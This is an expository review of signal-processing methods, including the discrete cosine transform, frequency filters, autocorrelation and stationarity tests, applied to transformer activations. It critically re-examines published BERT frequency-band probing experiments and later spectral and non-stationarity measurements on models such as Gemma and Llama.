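# Signal-processing methods for analysing neural network activations

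## Activations as signals: the background

Signal processing is the study of ordered measurements, such as the air pressure at a microphone over time or the brightness along a row of pixels. Its methods separate slow variation from fast variation, find repeating patterns, and detect departures from a signal's usual behaviour. An artificial neural network also produces ordered numbers in the form of activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output, and researchers can record all of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Treating activations as signals is one way to study those mechanisms. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

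### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present everything that follows as a series of additions to one running vector per token. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and that row is the starting vector. Each layer then adds to the vector twice:

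mᵢ = xᵢ(l−1) + Attention(x₁(l−1), …, xᵢ(l−1))

xᵢ(l) = mᵢ + FeedForward(mᵢ)

Here xᵢ(l) is the vector at position i after layer l. The attention block is the only part that moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads. Each head assigns positive weights that sum to one to the positions up to i, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Modern models also rescale the vector before each block, which the two equations leave out.

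Researchers usually call the running vector the residual stream. Both blocks only add to it, so the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus the output of every block. An unembedding matrix converts this final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A full recording has three indices: token position, layer, and coordinate within the vector. Fixing the layer and coordinate and moving along the text gives a sequence of numbers. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) did this with BERT, a Google model whose attention covers the positions on both sides of a token. Across a 512-token input, each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's output gives a signal of 512 numbers. They call such a coordinate a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues use that word only for the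 numbers just after the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block, so "neuron" may mean different things in different papers.

A single coordinate of an activation vector seldom has just one meaning. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers often work around this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that they train on recorded activations. For each activation vector x, the SAE computes a long list of strengths a₁, a₂, … and rebuilds the vector as x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions in a large learned dictionary and b is a constant vector. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once, so only a few strengths are nonzero on each token. The SAE needs no labels, so people work out afterwards what a direction stands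 for, usually by looking at the texts on which its strength is high.

A probe, by contrast, starts from a property that the researcher has already chosen. It is a small classifier trained to predict that property from the network's activations, while the network stays fixed. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, trained probes to predict a token's part of speech from BERT's vectors. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, which gives one number per token. Probe scores and SAE strengths along a text are therefore signals too, and can be analysed with the same methods as a single coordinate.

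### Orderings that make a signal

Frequency measures how quickly a value changes from one sample to the next, so it requires an axis along which the samples are ordered. Activations have three such axes. A graph that links tokens to one another does not order them, but frequency can still be defined on it by comparing neighbouring tokens.

| Axis | Number of samples | Spacing | Meaning of "high frequency" |
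|---|---|---|---|
| Token axis | One per token: 512 for a full BERT input, far more in recent models | One token, whatever its length in letters | The value changes from each token to the next |
| Layer axis | One per layer, usually a few dozen or fewer | One layer, though each layer has its own weights | The value rises and falls between adjacent layers |
| Input-value axis | One per number that the experimenter feeds in | Set by the experimenter, usually 1 | The value differs between neighbouring numbers such as 41 and 42 |
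| Token graph | One per token | None; links of varying strength take its place | Strongly linked tokens have very different values |

The token and layer axes come from a single run of the network, while the input-value axis combines many runs. An experimenter runs the network once for each number, records the same activation each time, and orders the results by the size of the number. The input-value axis matters because some networks appear to compute with waves along it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) with a strategy resembling a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

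Software stores the neurons of a layer in a row, but their order is arbitrary, so neuron number is not a meaningful fifth axis. Ferrando and colleagues show that in a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden coordinates in any way and have the next matrix reverse the rotation without changing the output. A nonlinear function between the two matrices rules out most rotations but still allows renumbering, because it acts on each neuron's value separately. An engineer could shuffle all the neurons in a feed-forward block and shuffle the rows of the second matrix to match, and the network would give the same output for every text. A Fourier transform over neuron number would give a different spectrum for each of these equivalent networks, so the spectrum would depend on how the neurons are stored rather than on what the network computes.

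Vocabulary numbers likewise have no order that the network can exploit, so token 5,001 is not "near" token 5,000. A tokenizer may well give common tokens low numbers, but the model uses a token's number only to find its row of the embedding matrix. Swapping two tokens' numbers together with their rows and scores changes nothing else.

### The discrete cosine transform

The tool that does most of the work on the token axis is the discrete cosine transform (DCT). It rewrites N real numbers x(0), …, x(N−1) as N weights on cosine waves of rising frequency. Tamkin and colleagues use this form:

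f(k) = Σ x(n) · cos( (π/N)(n + ½)k ),  summing over n = 0, …, N−1, for each k = 0, …, N−1

Each coefficient f(k) is a dot product, so it is large when the signal resembles wave number k. Wave 0 is flat, and f(0) is simply the sum of the samples. Wave k takes 2N/k samples to complete one cycle. MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025), a lecture handout, shows that the waves are orthogonal: the dot product of any two different waves is zero, while the dot product of a wave with itself is N for the flat wave and N/2 for the others. This is why the coefficients lose nothing. The inverse transform only has to divide by those lengths:

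x(n) = f(0)/N + (2/N) Σ f(k) · cos( (π/N)(n + ½)k ),  summing over k = 1, …, N−1

The handout puts the scaling factor 1/N into the coefficients, but many software libraries use square roots instead, so raw coefficients from two papers may not be comparable.

The four-sample sequence (1, 1, 3, 3) is a step up, and its coefficients are about (8, −2.61, 0, 1.08). The 8 is the sum of the samples, so their mean is 2. The −2.61 is the coefficient of a wave that falls through half a cycle over the four samples, and the minus sign turns the fall into a rise. The 1.08 is the coefficient of the fastest wave, which sharpens the step. Setting the last two coefficients to zero and inverting the transform gives about (0.79, 1.50, 2.50, 3.21), a smoothed step.

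That operation is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. The matching high-pass filter keeps what the low-pass filter removes, here about (0.21, −0.50, 0.50, −0.21), so the two outputs add up to the original. A band-pass filter keeps a middle range of frequencies. The smoothed step slightly overshoots the original, running from 0.79 to 3.21 instead of from 1 to 3. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that cutting frequencies off completely can create such artefacts, and that gentler cut-offs reduce them but let some unwanted frequencies through.

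The power spectrum shows how a signal's energy (the sum of its squared samples) is divided among the frequencies. In the example, the energy is 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20. Squaring the coefficients and dividing by the same lengths as before gives 16 for the flat wave, 3.41 for wave 1, 0 for wave 2 and 0.59 for wave 3, which also add up to 20. Analysts often drop the flat term because a large mean can hide the other terms. Wave 1 then has 85 per cent of the remaining 4 units.

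Renumbering the neurons changes the coefficients. If the four numbers in the example were the activations of four neurons, then (1, 3, 1, 3) would describe the same layer with its neurons numbered differently. Its coefficients are about (8, −1.08, 0, −2.61), so the fastest wave now has the 85 per cent.

The discrete Fourier transform uses sines as well as cosines and treats the signal as if it repeated. For a ramp, this creates a sudden drop from the last sample back to the first, which adds high frequencies that the ramp itself lacks. The DCT in effect adds a mirror image after the signal before repeating it. As MIT explains, the values then join up at the edges, though the slope may not. This suits text, whose last token does not lead back to its first. In modular addition the numbers wrap around, so the Fourier transform is the natural choice.

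MIT's *Sampling and Aliasing* (2026) states that the highest frequency samples can represent is half the sampling rate. With one sample per token, that is half a cycle per token, so no wave with a period shorter than two tokens can appear in the spectrum. Faster waves appear as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. Suppose an activation repeats every 4 integers and an experimenter feeds in only every fifth integer. The recording will show a clean wave with a period of 20. Aliasing is less of a risk along the token and layer axes, because the residual stream has no values between one token and the next, but the risk returns when an analyst skips tokens to save computation.

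The number of samples also limits what can be measured at low frequencies. A signal over 12 layers has 12 coefficients. One is for the flat wave, and the others are for waves with periods of 24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and so on, down to about 2.2 layers. The 24-layer wave completes only half a cycle, so a claim about slow rhythms across depth may rest on a single coefficient.

### Autocorrelation, stationarity and linear systems

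Autocorrelation describes the same variation without waves, by correlating a signal with a copy of itself shifted by some number of samples, called the lag. Subtracting the mean from the example gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying this by a copy shifted one place, adding up the overlapping products and dividing by the total energy of 4 gives an autocorrelation of 0.25 at lag 1. The same calculation gives −0.5 at lag 2. A slowly varying signal has high autocorrelation at short lags, and a signal that repeats every ten samples has a peak at lag 10.

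A signal is stationary if its statistics do not depend on position. Spectral analysis generally needs only the weak version, which requires a constant mean and a correlation between two positions that depends only on the distance between them. The mean and correlation are averages over all the signals that the source could produce, not over one recording. Testing whether activations are stationary therefore means comparing positions, for example 10 and 400, across many texts. A single text can replace many only if we also assume that averages along it converge to averages across texts.

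The DCT of any sequence can be computed and inverted exactly, whether or not the sequence is stationary. If the signal is weakly stationary, its power spectrum also describes the process as a whole rather than one stretch of it, and contains the same information as the autocorrelation (each is a Fourier transform of the other). Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, recounts that the inventors of the DCT derived it in 1974 from a class of stationary signals in which the correlation between samples j and k is ρ to the power |j − k|, with ρ close to 1. For these signals the DCT comes close to the best possible compression. If the mean drifts, the signal is not stationary, and the drift adds low-frequency energy to the spectrum. The step (1, 1, 3, 3) could be part of a slow wave or a permanent change of level, and its four DCT coefficients are the same in both cases.

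There is little reason to expect a transformer's activations to be stationary. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, while the five-hundredth can also attend to the 499 tokens before it. Measured activations do often depend on position.

A system is anything that turns one signal into another. MIT's *Systems* (2024) calls a system linear if its response to a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of its responses to each input, and time-invariant if delaying the input only delays the output by the same amount. The three-point averager, which replaces every sample with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, has both properties, so it is a linear time-invariant system. Multiplying each sample by its own position, y(n) = n·x(n), is linear but not time-invariant. Adding 1 to every sample is not linear in this sense, even though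 the graph of output against input is a straight line.

These systems matter because they cannot create new frequencies. An input wave keeps its period, though its size and position may change, so one multiplier and one shift per frequency describe the system completely. Applied to the example, with the end values repeated at the edges, the averager gives (1, 1.67, 2.33, 3). In the DCT, this multiplies wave 1 by 0.80 and wave 3 by −0.14 and leaves the mean unchanged. A transformer layer is not a system of this kind, since its attention weights depend on the text and its feed-forward block is nonlinear. We can safely say that a layer's output has more slow variation than its input, but saying that the layer "amplifies low frequencies" also assumes that it would treat those frequencies the same way in another text.

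Strang also shows that the DCT's waves are the eigenvectors of a matrix that compares each sample with its neighbours. The eigenvalues, 2 − 2cos(πk/N), grow as the waves get rougher. Frequency in this sense depends only on which samples are neighbours, so the idea also applies to a graph of tokens.

### Existence, prediction and use

A spectrum of activations can support three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that a pattern exists, that it predicts something, and that the network uses it.

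It is hard to establish that a pattern exists, because every sequence has a spectrum and even random numbers produce peaks. The remedy is to compare the real data with surrogates, which are artificial data that keep some chosen statistics and destroy the rest. In the four-sample example, wave 1 had 85 per cent of the energy around the mean, but this is weak evidence of slow variation. The values 1, 1, 3, 3 have six distinct arrangements, and two of them give wave 1 that same share, so shuffling alone would produce the result one time in three. Longer signals allow sharper tests, but because shuffling destroys all dependence between neighbours, a difference from shuffled data shows only that the order matters in some way.

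Testing whether a pattern in the activations predicts a property requires a probe or other detector, data not used to train it, and a baseline for comparison. Tamkin and colleagues compared probes on filtered activations with probes on the original ones, which shows whether a frequency band retains, loses or even clarifies the information. A good score does not show that the network uses the pattern. Probes detect correlations rather than causes, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem in the field. A probe for topic might succeed because certain words are common in certain topics, and even a genuine trace of the topic may lie along a direction that later layers barely use.

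To show that a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to remove or alter the pattern, let the rest of the network run, and measure how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same approach for inputs, where researchers delete a token or add noise to it and record the change in the predicted probability. Filters suit this purpose well because a researcher can remove a single frequency band, invert the transform and put the result back into the residual stream. However, the altered vectors may be unlike any that the later layers received in training, so a drop in performance could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the band. A fair test therefore also removes a different band of equal energy to see whether performance drops as much.

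## Filtering activations along the text

In 2020 Tamkin and colleagues applied filters along the token axis to separate information about single words from information about whole documents in BERT's activations. They reasoned that part of speech changes from word to word while a document's topic hardly changes, so information about part of speech should lie at high frequencies and information about topic at low ones. BERT is old and small by current standards (the base version has 108 million parameters), but later work still builds on this experiment.

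### Five frequency bands in BERT

Tamkin and colleagues filtered each coordinate of BERT's output separately. They computed its DCT along the text, set every coefficient outside a chosen band to zero, and inverted the transform. Each token then has a new vector of the usual size, and a linear probe can be trained to predict a label from it.

They predicted three kinds of label from the filtered vectors. Parts of speech, taken from the Penn Treebank collection of annotated English, were easiest to predict from the highest band, but the unfiltered vectors worked better still. Dialogue acts, such as an apology or a hedge, were labelled in transcripts of telephone conversations. They were easiest to predict from the middle band, which worked about as well as the unfiltered vectors. The topic label was which of 20 internet newsgroups a message came from. It was easiest to predict from the lowest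 band, which worked clearly better than the unfiltered vectors.

*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the part-of-speech and topic experiments with the same bands and slightly different versions of the data, and reported the accuracies below. Guessing among the 20 topics gives an accuracy of about 5 per cent.

| Band and intended scale | DCT indices | Printed period (tokens) | Actual period at N = 512 (tokens) | Part of speech (%) | Topic (%) |
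|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW (document) | 0–1 | 256 and above | 1,024, and the flat wave | 21.9 | 71.2 |
| MID-LOW (paragraph) | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| MID (sentence) | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| MID-HIGH (clause) | 34–129 | 2–8 | 7.9–30 | 48.6 | 5.6 |
| HIGH (word) | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2.0–7.9 | 90.6 | 5.6 |
| Unfiltered | all | | | 95.8 | 41.3 |

The probe predicts the topic from one token's vector at a time, which is much harder than classifying a whole message, so its scores look poor next to those of ordinary text classifiers. A reviewer of Tamkin and colleagues' NeurIPS paper objected that other work had reached 86.8 per cent on the newsgroup data, compared with the paper's 32 per cent for BERT.

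### The periods of the bands

The periods that Tamkin and colleagues report are too short, mostly by a factor of about four. The wave with index k has a period of 2N/k tokens in an input of N tokens, so with 512 tokens, the wave with index 8 completes four cycles of 128 tokens each. They instead count 2 × 8 = 16 cycles, which gives a period of 32 tokens. They also assign periods of one to two tokens to the HIGH band, which is below the sampling limit of two.

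The accuracies are unaffected, because the filters select indices rather than periods, but the linguistic labels no longer fit the bands. The "word" band includes waves almost eight tokens long, so it can also hold information about phrases. The "sentence" band, which worked best for dialogue acts, covers periods of 31 to 114 tokens. The period of a given index also depends on the length of the text. In a 64-token text, index 8 has a period of 16 tokens.

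No corrected table seems to have appeared. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also describe the fastest wave as completing one cycle per token. Skeptric's *Language Through Prism* (2020), a blog post about the experiment, repeats the printed periods. *Empirical 5/3 Spectral Scaling in Contextual Representations of Language* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) correctly gives the fastest wave a period of two tokens.

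### How much of the topic result is averaging

The LOW filter itself combines information from across the text, so results obtained with it do not by themselves show that BERT stores a document's topic in a slowly varying part of its activations. The filter keeps only f(0) and f(1), so the filtered vector at each token is the mean of all the vectors in the text plus one gentle slope from beginning to end. In a 512-token text, a token's own vector has a weight of at most 3/512, or about 0.6 per cent, in its filtered vector. The rest comes from other tokens, including later ones.

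Suppose the word "orbit" occurs once in a message about spaceflight. After filtering, every token's vector contains a trace of the vector for "orbit", even at "the" and "of". A probe may then detect the topic at "the" even if BERT stored nothing about spaceflight there. Averaging also cancels variation between words that is unrelated to the topic. The Skeptric post attributes the topic result to a better average, but it wrongly assumes that the unfiltered probe also averaged over the document.

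Every wave except the flat one sums to zero over the text, so if a filter removes the flat wave, each coordinate averages to zero in every document. A linear probe for topic computes each topic's score as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so its average scores in every document are those constants. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is a convex function of the scores, which means its average over the tokens is never lower than its value at the average scores. The probe therefore cannot achieve a lower training loss than it would by ignoring the activations and guessing from how common each topic is.

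This holds for any network and any label that stays the same throughout a text, so the chance-level topic scores in the three highest bands are not evidence about BERT. The 18.4 per cent score in the MID-LOW band suggests that the average was not exactly zero there, which could happen if short texts were padded before filtering. If the filter keeps the flat wave, then by the same inequality the other waves can only raise the training loss, so the best topic filter for this kind of probe is the mean.

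Dialogue acts are similar on a smaller scale. Each label stays constant over an utterance and then changes, so a filter that averages over roughly one utterance should help. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the labels change as well as what BERT has encoded. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Tamkin and colleagues' paper made the related criticism that the evidence for timescales in BERT depends on the chosen tasks having those timescales, and that three tasks are few.

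A linear probe on the HIGH band reaches 90.6 per cent accuracy on part of speech, so most of the information it needs for that task remains after variation with a period longer than eight tokens is removed. On topic, a probe on the unfiltered vectors reaches 41.3 per cent, far above chance, so the vectors at single tokens carry some information about topic. Part of that information may be the identity of the word at that position.

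Mean pooling, which replaces every vector with the document's mean, is the obvious control. If it gave the same topic accuracy as the LOW filter, the frequency analysis would have added nothing to an ordinary average. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues remark that their results explain why mean-pooled sentence vectors can work well, but neither they nor Tamkin and colleagues ran this comparison. A second control would apply the LOW filter to BERT's starting vectors, which depend only on the word and its position. If topic accuracy were just as high with these vectors, the choice of words alone could explain the result. One could also train an unfiltered probe only on words such as "the", which reveal little about the topic by themselves, to find out what BERT stores at individual tokens. Nobody seems to have published these controls for the band experiment.

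### Learning the weights of the frequencies

Fixed bands either keep a frequency or remove it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues replaced them with 512 adjustable weights between 0 and 1, one per frequency, and trained these together with the probe while keeping the language model unchanged. For shorter texts, they averaged neighbouring weights to match the smaller number of frequencies. In English, the learned filter reached 95.9 per cent on part of speech and 72.1 per cent on topic, slightly above the best alternatives in the table. For part of speech, it kept much of the lower frequencies as well as the high ones.

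They then used a multilingual version of BERT on seven tasks across six languages: German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Three tasks label individual words, and the other four assign one label to a whole input.

| Task | Label applies to | Unfiltered (%) | Learned filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Word | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | Word | 78.6 | 79.3 |
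| Names of people, places and organisations | Word | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Whether an answer to a question is correct | Whole input | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment of a product review | Whole input | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| Product category of a review | Whole input | 27.1 | 37.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Whole input | 44.1 | 56.3 |

All the large gains are in tasks with one label per input, where the filters kept mainly low frequencies. The averaging argument predicts this for any network. The question-answering filter passed somewhat more of the higher frequencies, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute to the task's need for finer detail. The short inputs may also contribute. In a 16-token text, the weight of the flat wave is the average of the first 32 learned weights, so a filter that keeps only the mean can look much broader than it is.

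The filters for different languages overlapped by 94 to 98 per cent within a task. This is unsurprising for whole-input labels, since the mean is the best choice in every language. In the word-level tasks, the filters for grammatical relations gave most weight to medium-high frequencies, which is consistent with these relations spanning several words. The filters for names gave more weight to low frequencies than those for part of speech did. Filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in these word-level tasks.

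### Imposing filters during training

Tamkin and colleagues also built the bands into the model with a prism layer, which divides BERT's 768 output coordinates into five groups and applies a different band-pass filter to each. They added it after the last layer and trained the model for another 50,000 steps on Wikipedia text, using BERT's original task of predicting hidden words. For comparison, they gave an unmodified BERT the same extra training.

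| Task | BERT with extra training (%) | BERT with prism layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2 | 51.0 |
| Dialogue acts | 47.1 | 54.0 |
| Part of speech | 95.9 | 94.4 |

The differences are large compared with the variation over three runs, but the averaging problem applies here too, because a probe on the prism model receives 154 coordinates that are nearly constant across the document, while plain BERT provides none. Those low-frequency coordinates alone gave 45.1 per cent on topic, most of the full model's score. The high-frequency group gave 5.3 per cent, which is chance level. A model with a prism layer after every BERT layer scored 45.2 per cent on topic and 51.8 per cent on dialogue acts, worse than the model with a single prism layer at the end.

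Tamkin and colleagues also tested the model's predictions by hiding 100 consecutive tokens in the middle of a text, so that the model had to rely on distant context. The prism model gave the correct words higher probabilities than plain BERT did. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the prism model did worse outside the hidden stretch, and Skeptric wondered whether it was just guessing common words more often. The low-pass filter also carries information from distant tokens directly into the hidden positions. The better predictions there show that this extra route is useful, but not whether BERT's attention learned to use more distant tokens.

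### Power spectra of later models

Probe results depend on the chosen labels, so it helps to examine the spectrum of the activations by itself. Most research on later models has taken this approach. In *Fourier Transformer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) computed spectra along the token axis for every layer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and averaged them over all coordinates and many Wikipedia texts. The spectrum of the word embeddings was nearly flat, apart from a few low-frequency spikes. In deeper layers, energy shifted increasingly towards low frequencies.

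Neighbouring tokens therefore become more alike with depth. Attention may explain this, because it takes weighted averages over tokens, so tokens that attend to the same places have similar vectors added to them. The averaged spectrum does not show whether all coordinates behave this way, because a few coordinates with large values could dominate it.

He and colleagues used the finding to make transformers faster. Between layers, they discarded high-frequency coefficients and inverted the transform at a shorter length, so later layers had fewer vectors to process. BART, a model that encodes one text and generates another, still performed fairly well after fine-tuning with up to 70 per cent of the coefficients removed. Fine-tuning let the network adjust to the removal, so we cannot infer from this result how much the original BART relied on those frequencies.

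Yang and colleagues extended the measurements to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and to Chinese, German and Japanese versions of BERT. They took texts of 1,200 tokens and analysed the differences between the final-layer vectors of consecutive tokens. For periods between about 10 and 100 tokens, the spectral power of these differences grew roughly as frequency to the 5/3, both in human writing and in text from DeepSeek-V3.

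Taking differences multiplies the power at frequency f, in radians per token, by 4 sin²(f/2), which is close to f² for slow waves. Dividing by this factor shows that the power of the original activations falls as f to the power −1/3, so a wave with a period of 100 tokens has about 2.2 times the power of one with a period of 10. Vectors in random order would have a flat spectrum, and their differences would have an exponent near 2. The effect is therefore the gap between the measured exponent of 5/3 and 2, which is a moderate tilt towards low frequencies. The spectra's very close fit to a power law is weak evidence of anything special, because differencing random vectors would also produce an almost perfect power law.

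The controls are more persuasive. The 5/3 exponent disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the vectors, and it was absent from static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The exponent therefore depends on both order and context. How it changes with depth varies between models. In the German and Japanese BERTs, it moved almost steadily towards 5/3. In GPT-OSS, it was about 1.5 from roughly the seventh to the nineteenth layer and rose again near the end, so the tilt towards low frequencies was strongest in the middle of the network.

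### Causal filters

A filter is causal if each output depends only on the current and earlier samples. A running mean of the last 21 tokens is causal, but a DCT filter is not, because every coefficient depends on the whole text. In a left-to-right model, the activation at token 50 cannot depend on token 400, but after DCT filtering it does. A probe on the filtered activations might appear to show that the model anticipates later text, when the filter has in fact moved that information to earlier positions. This matters less in BERT, where attention already lets later tokens influence earlier ones.

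Causal filters rule out this error but add a delay, which is about 10 tokens for the 21-token running mean. They still average over earlier tokens, so a topic probe would need a running-mean baseline as well. No one seems to have published the band experiment with causal filters on a left-to-right model.

In *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models*, Verma and Pilanci (2024) used causal filters to train a small GPT-like model with eight layers that predicts text one character at a time. A DCT over the whole text would have given the model access to the characters it was supposed to predict, so they passed each coordinate between layers through 144 learned filters, each covering seven characters. They set negative outputs to zero, multiplied each result by a learned weight, and added the sum back to the original signal.

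The test loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct character) fell from 1.04 to 1.02, and to 1.01 with a mixture of filters between 3 and 31 characters long. A loss of 1.04 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.83 equally likely characters, and a loss of 1.01 to choosing among about 2.75. The learned filters did not look like sine waves, and many resembled sudden onsets.

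The added component helps this model learn, but that doesn't show that an ordinary GPT organises its activations by frequency, because the rest of this network was trained together with the filters. Frequency may not be the reason for the gain, since short filters also give every layer direct access to the preceding characters. The component also sets negative outputs to zero, which makes it nonlinear, so it can create frequencies that its input lacks. Verma and Pilanci compared the model with one that had no such component. A comparison with another learned component of equal size would be more informative, and a NeurIPS reviewer had asked for much the same test of the prism layer.

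### Artefacts of sharp band edges

On a long text, a sharp cut-off can produce ripples as well as the overshoot seen in the four-sample step. Suppose a coordinate is 1 at a single token in the middle of a 512-token text and 0 everywhere else. A filter that keeps indices 0 to 33 turns this spike into a hump about 0.065 high. The filtered signal falls to zero about 15 tokens away on either side, dips to about −0.014 at 22 tokens, and continues in shrinking ripples that repeat roughly every 31 tokens, the period of the fastest wave kept. One unusual token can therefore look like a rhythm in the text when the analyst's choice of cut-off produced it. At a sudden change of level, the same effect makes the filtered signal overshoot by about 9 per cent of the jump.

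Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, used gentler filters. They split activations from all layers of BERT into eight bands, from periods of 2–4 words to more than 256 words. They then used these bands to predict brain scans of nine people who read and listened to the same stories. Each filter was a cosine wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve that fades out at both ends, which makes the ripples much smaller. They also added mirrored copies of the signal before its start and after its end to prevent distortions there.

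Chen and colleagues made the bands wide enough to keep leakage from neighbouring frequencies small. Each point in the brain responded most to similar timescales in reading and listening, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.58 in individual participants. Averaging over words is harmless in this study because the filtered activations are used to describe the story, and the conclusion is about the brain, not about what BERT stores at each token.

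## Whether activations are stationary, and methods that do not assume it

Frequency filters, such as the bands for BERT, treat every stretch of a text in the same way. This makes sense if the signal is stationary, because one power spectrum then describes how any stretch varies, one baseline (a mean and a usual spread) shows which values are abnormal, and one filter gives the best weights for removing noise or predicting the next value. An analyst can estimate each of these once and use it at every position.

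Treating a nonstationary signal as stationary can distort the baseline for detecting unusual tokens, even when it barely affects prediction. Suppose an activation has mean 0 and variance 1 at every token, and the best prediction of its next value is ρ times the current one. If ρ is 0.9 in the first half of the text and 0.5 in the second, the lowest possible mean squared errors are 0.19 and 0.75. Using 0.7 throughout raises each error by only 0.04, to 0.23 and 0.79. But the average error, 0.51, is more than twice the normal level in the first half and about two thirds of the normal level in the second. An alarm based on that average would miss unusual tokens in the first half and go off too often in the second.

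### Measurements on Gemma and Llama

The most direct evidence comes from *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which recorded activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Each activation vector has 2,304 coordinates in the Gemma model and 4,096 in the Llama model.

They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of directions in use, at each position. They took the activation at one position from many texts, scaled every vector to length 1, and averaged the squared dot products between vectors from different texts:

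intrinsic dimension = 1 / average of (x · x′)²

If the vectors spread their energy evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the formula gives k. In both models the estimate rose steadily with position.

For comparison, Lubana and colleagues built a stationary surrogate by shuffling the positions within each text independently. After shuffling, every position is equally likely to hold an early or a late activation, so the intrinsic dimension must be the same at every position apart from sampling noise, and it was nearly constant. The rise in the real data therefore shows that the distribution of activations scaled to length 1 changes with position, which is enough to refute stationarity.

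Lubana and colleagues also infer from the rise in intrinsic dimension that later activations need more concepts to explain them, which doesn't follow. Suppose every text is about one of 100 topics, and every activation lies along the direction of its text's topic. The intrinsic dimension is 100, yet each activation contains a single concept. The measured rise may only mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on.

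Second, they measured autocorrelation by computing the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between the activations of tokens at evenly spaced positions and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In both models, the similarity at a given lag differed noticeably between positions. Gemma's results were similar on web text, simple stories and code.

The surrogate for this measurement is weaker. Lubana and colleagues took the table of similarities between all pairs of positions and replaced each entry with the average for its lag. The resulting table is stationary by construction, but it is a smoothed copy of the measured similarities rather than artificial data put through the same calculation. It has almost no sampling noise, so it can't show how uneven the similarities of a stationary signal would look with the same number of texts. A stricter test would be to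 generate random sequences with the same average correlation at each lag and compute their similarities in the same way.

The third measurement was how much of an activation's variance lies within the span of its context, meaning the set of all weighted sums of the preceding activations. With 500 preceding tokens, up to 80 per cent did. This number needs a baseline, because 500 random vectors already span about 22 per cent (500/2,304) of a 2,304-dimensional space and about 12 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The published plots include a baseline, but the paper doesn't define it.

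Even 22 per cent is probably too low a baseline for Gemma. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 500 activations from an unrelated text would probably cover most of the directions that matter. The share they explain is the natural control. Explaining an activation is also a weaker result than predicting it, because the 500 weights are fitted to that same activation. Predicting it would require fixing the weights beforehand.

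### Dependence and drift

These three results concern two different properties, independence and stationarity. Correlation between tokens shows that they are not independent, but it is evidence against stationarity only if it varies with position. For example, the signals from which the DCT was derived, with correlation ρ to the power |j − k|, are strongly dependent but stationary. Independent noise that doubles in size halfway through every text is not stationary. The 80 per cent figure, even with a proper baseline, is therefore evidence only against independence. The evidence against stationarity comes from the intrinsic dimension and the uneven autocorrelation.

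Changes of topic or scene don't refute stationarity by themselves either. If scene changes are equally likely at every position, the collection of stories as a whole can be stationary even though a single story seems to have several activation levels. To correct for drift that depends on position, an analyst can subtract the average activation at each position, computed over many texts, and divide by the spread at that position. This corrects the baseline but not the autocorrelation or the effect of a change of subject in the middle of one text.

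### Extreme values at the first token

The first token is a separate cause of non-stationarity. In many language models, a few coordinates of its activation vector are hundreds or thousands of times their usual size. These are called massive activations. Attention heads at later positions also put much of their weight on the first token even when it has no useful content, which makes it an attention sink. The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token has information it can use.

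One such token can dominate a spectrum. Suppose a coordinate is 100 at the first of 512 tokens and random noise with variance 1 at the others. The first token has about 95 per cent of the energy. Its DCT coefficients are 100·cos(πk/1,024), which are largest at low frequencies, so about 80 per cent of the total energy falls in the lower half of the spectrum. The coordinate therefore seems to vary slowly across the text, even though 511 of its 512 values are noise.

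Leaving out the first token solves most of this problem and is still current practice. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) removed the beginning-of-sequence position from their training activations. Some models also produce extreme values at an early full stop or line break, so other positions are worth checking for outliers.

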